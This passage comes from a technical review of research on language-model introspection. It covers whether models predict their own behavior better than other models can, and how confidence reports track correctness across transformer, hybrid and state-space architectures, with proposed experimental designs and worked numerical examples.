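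The advantage disappeared on a more practical task, predicting whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent accuracy. Models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when the response they had to predict was long, such as a movie review.

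Binder and colleagues suspect that models predict their own behavior by simulating it, which would take two steps. If a network is asked for the second character of the word it would produce after "Near the summits of Mount", it might first compute "Fuji" and then extract the "u". Unless the network loops, it has to compute the word in an early enough layer to leave later layers for the second step.

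### An observer that is almost the same model

GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other. If models predict similar models better, each would predict itself more accurately than the other could, even without any special access. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including nearly identical models. They tested 21 open transformers with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including OLMo-2 models that differ only in their random seed.

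Their test uses two measures of a model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not. The direct measure comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

If the model assigns the first sentence four times the probability of the second, the difference in log probability is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies in the same way. They then correlated model A's prompted preferences with model B's direct ones for every pair of models, including each model with itself. If a model has privileged access, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than those of a very similar model.

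The researchers started with 1,048 sentence pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed. In a second experiment, models chose between two possible next words for 4,000 text openings. Half of the openings were nonsense or random words, so if models agreed on those, it couldn't be just because they all knew the right answer.

The models judged grammar well when asked, but their prompted preferences correlated only weakly with their own probabilities, at most 0.25. Those preferences did not correlate significantly more with a model's own probabilities than with those of a seed twin. After adjustment for how similar two models' probabilities were, pairs of models from different families scored about 0.05 higher than a model paired with itself, the opposite of what we would expect if models had privileged access to themselves. The word-prediction experiment showed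 the same pattern.

This weakens the main result of Binder and colleagues, since some or all of Llama's 17-point lead over GPT-4o could reflect how different the two models are. It does not refute it, because Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and the models in the earlier study could hardly predict themselves until they were fine-tuned. Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions. But he does not think the results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

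### Later tests with fine-tuning

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came close to training a near twin as the rival. They fine-tuned several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B, and a language model scored the descriptions on a scale up to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, but the older Llama 3 8B did just as well with 77.0, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. This fits the idea that accuracy depends on how similar a model is to the one it describes.

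The same experiment shows a problem for comparisons across architectures. Llama 3.1 70B has a wider residual stream, so the researchers had to translate each feature before the larger model could read it. The model scored 63.9 when the translation started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation to align the two models' activations. A hybrid describing a transformer's features could also score badly because of a poor translation. Predictions of answers avoid this problem because they require no translation.

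Two studies of the same pair of models disagree about whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether and how Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. Qwen was exactly right 83.4 percent of the time and Llama 58.1 percent. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained the same pair on a more varied set of 23,944 questions, such as whether a model would still misread a piece of code if someone renamed its variables. Neither model predicted itself better than the other did. The researchers suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that with such varied questions both models were still learning the target model's general behavior.

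Other results are just as mixed. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, although Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B showed a self-prediction advantage on one task. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models from records of their past behavior better than they predicted themselves from the same records, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.19 respectively. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model's own explanations helped observers predict it more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones.

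The test with changed behavior has held up better. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its original answers. A penalty kept its behavior close to the original, though it still drifted somewhat. Where the correct explanations for the old and new behavior differed, Qwen's explanations matched the new behavior 79 percent of the time, although it had trained only on explanations of the old behavior. Even when all the training explanations described Llama, whose correct explanations matched Qwen's on only 53 percent of questions, Qwen's explanations still fit its own behavior best. Without the penalty, however, they fit its original behavior better than its current behavior.

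These results suggest that forecasts can depend on the current network and not just on memorized facts about it. They don't show that an outside observer would do worse. Testing that would require comparing models.

### Crossing a transformer with a hybrid

No published self-prediction study appears to include a pure recurrent model, a state-space model or a looped transformer. Karvonen and colleagues trained one hybrid, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change its answers. On new questions it came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the same transcripts. But they trained no other model to predict the hybrid, so its score is not evidence of privileged access.

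A matched pair such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would make the test stricter. The two models had nearly the same training, so if each predicted itself better than the other did, a difference in general knowledge could hardly explain the lead. Similarity still could, because the architectures process text differently and each model is therefore more like itself than like the other. To check this, the researcher could train a second transformer that differs from the first only in its random seed. If the second transformer predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself, the hybrid's lower score in predicting the first would not be evidence of privileged access.

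The basic design needs four trained predictors, one for each combination of predictor and target. The following accuracies are invented.

| Predictor | Predicting the transformer | Predicting the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 62 | 60 |
| Hybrid | 50 | 66 |

The hybrid predicts its own behavior with 66 percent accuracy, and the transformer predicts its own with 62 percent, but the hybrid may just be easier to predict. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model that changes its answer after only 5 percent of edits. Always predicting "no change" for that model would be right 95 percent of the time. To correct for this, they subtract the score of such a simple rule from each model's score. Comparing two predictors of the same model also removes this effect, because both predict the same behavior.

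In the invented table, the transformer leads by 12 points when the target is the transformer, and the hybrid leads by 6 when the target is the hybrid. Each lead mixes a model's general skill at prediction with whatever advantage it has only about itself. If $s_{TH}$ is the transformer's accuracy about the hybrid, and the other scores follow the same pattern, then

$$s_{TT} - s_{HT} = (p_T - p_H) + a_T = 12$$

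$$s_{HH} - s_{TH} = (p_H - p_T) + a_H = 6$$

where $p$ is general skill and $a$ is the advantage in self-prediction, assuming that the effects simply add up. Adding the two equations cancels the skill terms and leaves $a_T + a_H = 18$, an average advantage of 9 points. The same calculation gives an average of about 15 points for Llama and GPT-4o in the study by Binder and colleagues.

However, the four scores can't show which architecture has the larger advantage, because they don't measure the difference in prediction skill. The researcher could estimate that difference by training both models to predict outside models. Suppose the transformer averages 55 percent on these and the hybrid 52. The transformer is 3 points better at prediction in general, so its advantage in predicting itself is $12 - 3 = 9$ points and the hybrid's is $6 + 3 = 9$. Neither architecture has the larger advantage,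 and the hybrid's self-prediction score is higher because it is 7 points easier to predict. The outside models should include both architectures, in case each model is better at predicting its own.

### Why only disagreements count

When two models would give the same answer, a correct prediction about one is also correct about the other. In another invented example, two models agree on 800 of 1,000 prompts, and every predictor is correct on 70 percent of these. On the other 200, each model predicts itself correctly 65 percent of the time and the other model 40 percent. Over all the prompts, self-prediction is 69 percent accurate and cross-prediction 64 percent, so the 25-point advantage on those 200 prompts shrinks to 5 points overall. Guo and colleagues likewise point out that their whole effect comes from cases where the old and new explanations differ.

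A matched pair will probably agree more often than GPT-4o and Llama did, so the researcher needs many prompts. She would need about 390 on which the models disagree to detect a difference between 55 and 45 percent with the usual error rates. If the models disagree on one prompt in five, she needs nearly 2,000 in total.

Keeping only the prompts where the two models disagree also creates a bias. For a yes-or-no property, the hybrid's own answer to these prompts is always wrong about the transformer. If that answer influences the hybrid's forecasts despite the training, the hybrid could score below 50 percent, and the transformer would seem to have more insight into itself than it does. An outside model trained to predict the transformer would be a fairer comparison, because its own answers should differ from the transformer's less often.

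A tendency to answer "yes" can distort raw accuracy, as it can in injection tests. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B almost never predicted this.

### Predicting what the model will forget

The way these architectures store text suggests that their self-predictions should differ about which items from a long text they will fail to recall. Psychologists study similar forecasts in people, called "judgments of learning", which Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) list in *Metacognition in LLMs* among the internal signals that people use to assess their own performance.

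The researcher could give a model a long phonebook and save the model's cache or recurrent state at the end. For each person listed, she would start two conversations from that saved point. In one, she would ask the model whether it could give the person's number correctly, and in the other she would ask for the number. Starting from the same point keeps earlier questions from altering the recurrent state. She would adjust the length of the phonebook until each model failed on perhaps a third of the entries, and train the predictors on other phonebooks. A pure state-space model would offer a clearer contrast with a transformer than a hybrid would, because a hybrid's attention layers also keep a cache.

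A transformer with full attention should fail mostly at retrieval, for example when two names are similar, while a state-space model may no longer have the entry in its state. The two models should therefore fail on different people, which would produce the disagreements that cross-prediction needs.

The signs of a coming failure may also differ. When an entry has faded from a recurrent state, the layer retrieves a weaker signal, which could warn of an error. An attention head returns a full average even when no key matches well. This difference might give the state-space model an advantage, but interference from other entries could hide the weaker signal, and some recurrent layers rescale their output, which could restore its strength. The "fuzzy memory" that Waleffe and colleagues observed might also make a wrong number seem familiar.

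An outside observer could learn simple rules for predicting what a model will forget, such as that older entries are more likely to disappear. The more closely a model's forgetting follows such rules, the more accurately it can forecast that forgetting without any privileged access. A small classifier that uses only an entry's position and its similarity to other entries would show how much the rules explain.

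The researcher can also erase one entry from the model's memory without changing the text. In a transformer, she would delete the keys and values for that entry's tokens. In a state-space model, she would process the phonebook again while blocking those tokens from entering the recurrent states. She would then confirm that the model can no longer recall the number and check whether its forecast changed for that person but not for the others. An observer with only the phonebook could not know which entry was missing from the model's memory.

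## Do confidence reports track correctness differently across architectures?

No published study appears to compare the confidence reports of a Mamba, RWKV or hybrid model with those of a transformer trained on the same text. In work on transformers, confidence reports seem to depend mostly on how hard a question looks to any model, and much less on what the particular model knows. A comparison across architectures would have to rule out this effect of general difficulty.

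### Three numbers called confidence

When a model answers "Canberra" to a question about the capital of Australia, researchers can measure its confidence in three ways. One is to record the probability the network gave each token as it wrote the answer. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the usual score is the average log probability:

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $t_{<i}$ is all the text before it. This score is not a self-report, because the model has made no statement about itself. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes it as a measure of fluency. It drops if the model is certain of the city but undecided between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

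Researchers can also show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "True". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that models predict their own correctness better than chance, according to the summary in Wang's *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of self-knowledge. This probability counts as a self-report, but it is more about the answer than the model, and another model could judge the answer "Canberra" just as well.

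The simplest self-report is a number the model states, such as "90 percent", but such numbers are coarse. Cacioli cites a finding by Yuyang Dai that more than 78 percent of replies on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values. Dai got more informative reports with a scale from 0 to 20, according to Liu and colleagues.

These methods can give different results for the same model. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that stated probabilities matched accuracy better than token probabilities did in several closed models, but the results for Llama 2 70B Chat were mixed. Prompt wording also matters, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold chosen under one prompt may not hold under another.

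### Why calibration cannot rank architectures

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is their accuracy and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. AUROC measures a separate property, sensitivity, which is the degree to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. In this invented example, two models answer the same 100 questions.

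| | Transformer | State-space model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given with 90% confidence | 100, of which 80 are right | 50, of which 40 are right |
| Answers given with 50% confidence | None | 50, of which 20 are right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Both models overstate their accuracy by 10 points in every bin, so they have the same ECE. But the transformer reports the same confidence for every answer, so its reports don't help identify its mistakes. The state-space model's 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,400 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 pairs, and the two answers tie in 1,000. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 1,700/2,400, or about 0.71.

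Differences in accuracy can also create a gap in ECE between models with equal self-knowledge. If the state-space model had also said 90 percent every time, its ECE would have been 0.30, three times the transformer's, although neither model's confidence would have indicated which answers were correct. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and in practice that differences in accuracy confound such comparisons. However, greater accuracy does not guarantee better calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

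How well confidence tracks correctness varies even within a single family of transformers, without any change from attention to recurrence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) measured confidence from both stated numbers and hedging language in the answers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE, stated number | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging language |
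|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.8 | 0.663 | 0.526 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.2 | 0.266 | 0.704 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 82.9 | 0.096 | 0.750 | 0.752 |

Letting the 14B model think before it answers cuts its expected calibration error (ECE) by almost two-thirds. The smaller model has far less sensitivity than the 14B model when it states its confidence as a number, but slightly more when the researchers score its hedging. If one of these were a Mamba model, which architecture came out ahead would depend on how confidence was measured.

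Training affects calibration at least as much as architecture does. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), asking a model whether its answer was true barely changed its expected calibration error, from 0.357 to 0.340, whereas reinforcement learning on stated confidence reduced it to 0.036.

### Correcting for skill

Psychologists have a measure that is meant to separate sensitivity from skill. They start with $d'$, the signal-detection score from injection tests, which describes how well a person tells two alternatives apart. A second quantity, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. The ratio

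$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

is 1 if the ratings use all the information behind the decisions and less than 1 if some of it is lost. For example, if a model separates true statements from false ones with a $d'$ of 2, but its confidence ratings would need only 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) recommends the framework for AI systems wherever it applies, while noting that recent work disputes whether the ratio is fully independent of skill.

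Cacioli explains that the ratio does not apply to open-ended questions. A model that answers "Canberra" has not chosen between two alternatives, so there is no $d'$ to divide by. Researchers who calculate a $d'$ anyway derive both parts of the ratio from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. Cacioli withdrew the ratios reported in earlier versions of the paper for this reason. Liu and colleagues' survey still includes them, along with ratios of roughly 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities on short-answer questions, which may have the same flaw.

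Cacioli's replacement works for any kind of question:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and the numerator is how much of that uncertainty the confidence score removes. A ratio of 0 means that the confidence score removes none of the uncertainty, and 1 means that it removes all of it. The table shows Cacioli's results for four transformers, using token probabilities. The AUROC and accuracy figures are for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions is a second question set.

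| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed, TriviaQA | Same, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 47.8 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 56.0 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 58.4 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 62.7 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

These transformers differ by up to 0.087 in AUROC, so a gap of that size between one transformer and one Mamba model would not be unusual. The ranking of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama also reverses between the two sets of questions.

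Errors in marking answers can change how the models rank. Cacioli's first scoring program missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's because it failed to recognize them inside longer sentences. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. The same problem could affect the comparison between Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid if one of them writes longer answers, which is a real possibility given how much their chat scores diverge after preference training.

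### Whose difficulty does a confidence report describe?

A model can achieve high sensitivity without access to its own states. If it has learned that language models tend to fail on obscure dates, it can report low confidence on every such question and usually be right. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting tested whether confidence reflects anything more specific than what is true of language models in general. They gave 20 models between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. Before each attempt, the model answered yes or no when asked whether it could solve the problem.

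Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models. Suppose Claude reports that it can answer a question and Gemini reports that it can't. If these reports reflect each model's own abilities, Claude should tend to be right and Gemini wrong. They measured this with Kendall's $\tau$, a correlation that is 0 if differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 if they match perfectly. The average was 0.037 on the general knowledge questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics problems.

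Even these small correlations mostly came from differences in overall ability. A stronger model that says "yes" more often will produce some matches even if its reports don't track which questions it can answer. When the researchers compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except one, which consisted of competition mathematics problems. On those problems, models trained to reason often wrote out an attempt before reporting whether they could solve the problem. The correlation was significant only when a reasoning model was compared with one without that training. A report based on a written attempt also fails the internality requirement, since anyone can read the attempt.

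Moran and Whiting shuffled the questions separately for each model to find out how much of its success at judging itself came from shared difficulty. Each "yes" or "no" stayed with its own result, so each model remained exactly as good at predicting itself, but the questions no longer matched across models. On all but the competition mathematics problems, $\tau$ was significantly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. The models' confidence therefore rises and falls together on real questions, and little of it is specific to any one model.

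They also compared a model's own judgment, averaged over 20 attempts, with the average judgment of all the models. The scores are AUROCs for predicting whether the named model was right.

| Questions | Model | Its own judgment | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Several academic subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
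| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| Competition mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The group average did better in six of the seven cases and tied in the other. This comparison is weaker evidence than the pairwise one, because averaging over many models removes errors that repeatedly questioning a single model does not. The pairwise test is also limited, because a single "yes" or "no" does not show the degree of confidence.

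Other studies found similar results. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models predict the correctness of answers from each of five models, and found no systematic advantage for a model predicting itself. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) attributes part of the shared signal to how well known the subject of a question is. GPT-4o's confidence correlated more strongly with the subject's fame (0.312) than with whether GPT-4o had known the fact (0.211). On questions about obscure subjects, confidence was still slightly higher when a model had known the answer, but this explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

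A model can also habitually report a similar level of confidence whether or not it is right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models had to guess which answer came from a teenager. Average confidence ranged from 62 to 88 percent across the models, and a confidence score was much more useful for identifying which model had given it than for predicting whether the guess was right.

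Wang's benchmark had slightly more favorable results. It tested 16 models in five ways, such as having them bet points on their answers, and their responses partly reflected which subjects they were weak in. Their ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.526. But Wang compared each model's bets only with its own results, so the models may just have learned which subjects are hard for language models in general. They also made little use of the information. When Wang gave them their own scores by subject, the rate at which they attempted and failed tasks in weak subjects stayed at about 60 percent. An outside system that took such tasks away from them cut the rate to 14 percent, partly because tasks taken away don't count as failures.

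### Private information that reports may not use

A model's activations may contain more information about whether it will answer correctly than its confidence reports do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations at the end of the question, and others used those of another model given the same question. Over all questions, probes that used the model's own activations did not consistently predict correctness better.

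The models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions. When Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes on the model's own activations did about 5 percent better on facts but no better in mathematics. The advantage on facts grew in deeper layers, which is consistent with the probe detecting whether the model has retrieved something from memory.

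Testing only on disagreements can exaggerate the advantage on facts, as it can in self-prediction, but it could not create an advantage if both networks held only the same general information about difficulty. Some model-specific information about facts therefore seems to exist, even if confidence reports contain little of it. Probes on looped models likewise detect more information than Ouro's confidence reports contain, though some of it reflects the difficulty of the question.

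Architecture might affect confidence reports because a transformer can attend to the cached tokens of its answer when it states its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies these paths by blocking attention between the answer, the line break after it and the point where the confidence score begins. Mamba has no such paths, so any trace of uncertainty has to remain in its recurrent state until the model is asked for its confidence.

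### A test inside a matched pair

A lower ECE or higher AUROC for a transformer than for a state-space model could reflect greater accuracy or better knowledge of which questions are hard for everyone. To exclude both, a researcher could compare right and wrong answers to the same question:

1. She samples each model's answers to every question 20 times. She keeps questions that both models get right about equally often, say 8 to 12 times out of 20.
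2. She shows every answer to both models and asks each for the probability that it is correct.
3. For each question, she counts the pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one gets the higher probability.

A model cannot rank these pairs by question difficulty, because both answers in a pair belong to the same question. It can still use its knowledge of the subject, so to control for this, both models rate the same answers. The transformer ranks a share $A_{TT}$ of the pairs of its own answers correctly, and the state-space model ranks a share $A_{ST}$ of those same pairs correctly. The difference $A_{TT} - A_{ST}$ measures the transformer's advantage in ranking its own answers. The researcher calculates the same difference for the state-space model's answers and corrects both differences for general skill at judging answers, as with the cross-prediction scores in the self-prediction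 test.

A researcher comparing two models also has to present every answer the same way, either as the model's own or as the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models give an answer more confidence when it is presented as their own than as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60 percent when it was presented as the model's. If each model saw its own answers labeled as its own and the other model's labeled as the user's, the labels alone could create a difference in confidence.

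Another version tests memory by adding neutral text of various lengths between the model's answer and the question about its confidence. The probability of the answer's tokens is a useful baseline because later text can't change it. Suppose the AUROC from token probabilities is 0.80 in both models, but as the added text gets longer, the AUROC from stated confidence stays at 0.75 in the transformer and falls from 0.75 to 0.60 in the state-space model. That would mean both models had equally useful information when they answered, but the state-space model lost access to it.

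### The nearest measurements

The closest figures for recurrent models are old and concern token probabilities, not self-reports. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) tested six translation systems, five of them built from LSTMs. Their calibration errors ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 percentage points, and five of the six were overconfident. In its most confident predictions, one English-to-Vietnamese system gave its tokens an average probability of 98 percent, but only 82 percent were right. These results don't show how much of the miscalibration came from the LSTMs, the translation task or the training data.

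Wang's benchmark includes one hybrid, Qwen3-Next-80B, which combines Gated DeltaNet layers with attention, although Wang lists it as "Dense". One experiment asked models to predict their success on tasks that combine two subjects, and measured how much larger their error was than on single-subject tasks. In the first version, with about 25 tasks, Qwen3-Next's excess error was 0.88, the fourth highest of 15 models. In a larger version with 112 tasks, it was 0.48, the fourth lowest of the 12 models with separately listed results. A score that changes this much between two versions of a test is weak evidence about architecture, and the benchmark includes no transformer with the same training for comparison.

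Cost does not explain the lack of a matched comparison. Cacioli ran 224,000 trials on models of seven to nine billion parameters with a single consumer graphics card, and Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B fall in that range. But Cacioli compressed the models' weights to fit them on the card, and Olmo Hybrid is sensitive to small rounding errors, so a fair comparison would need to run both Olmo models at higher precision.
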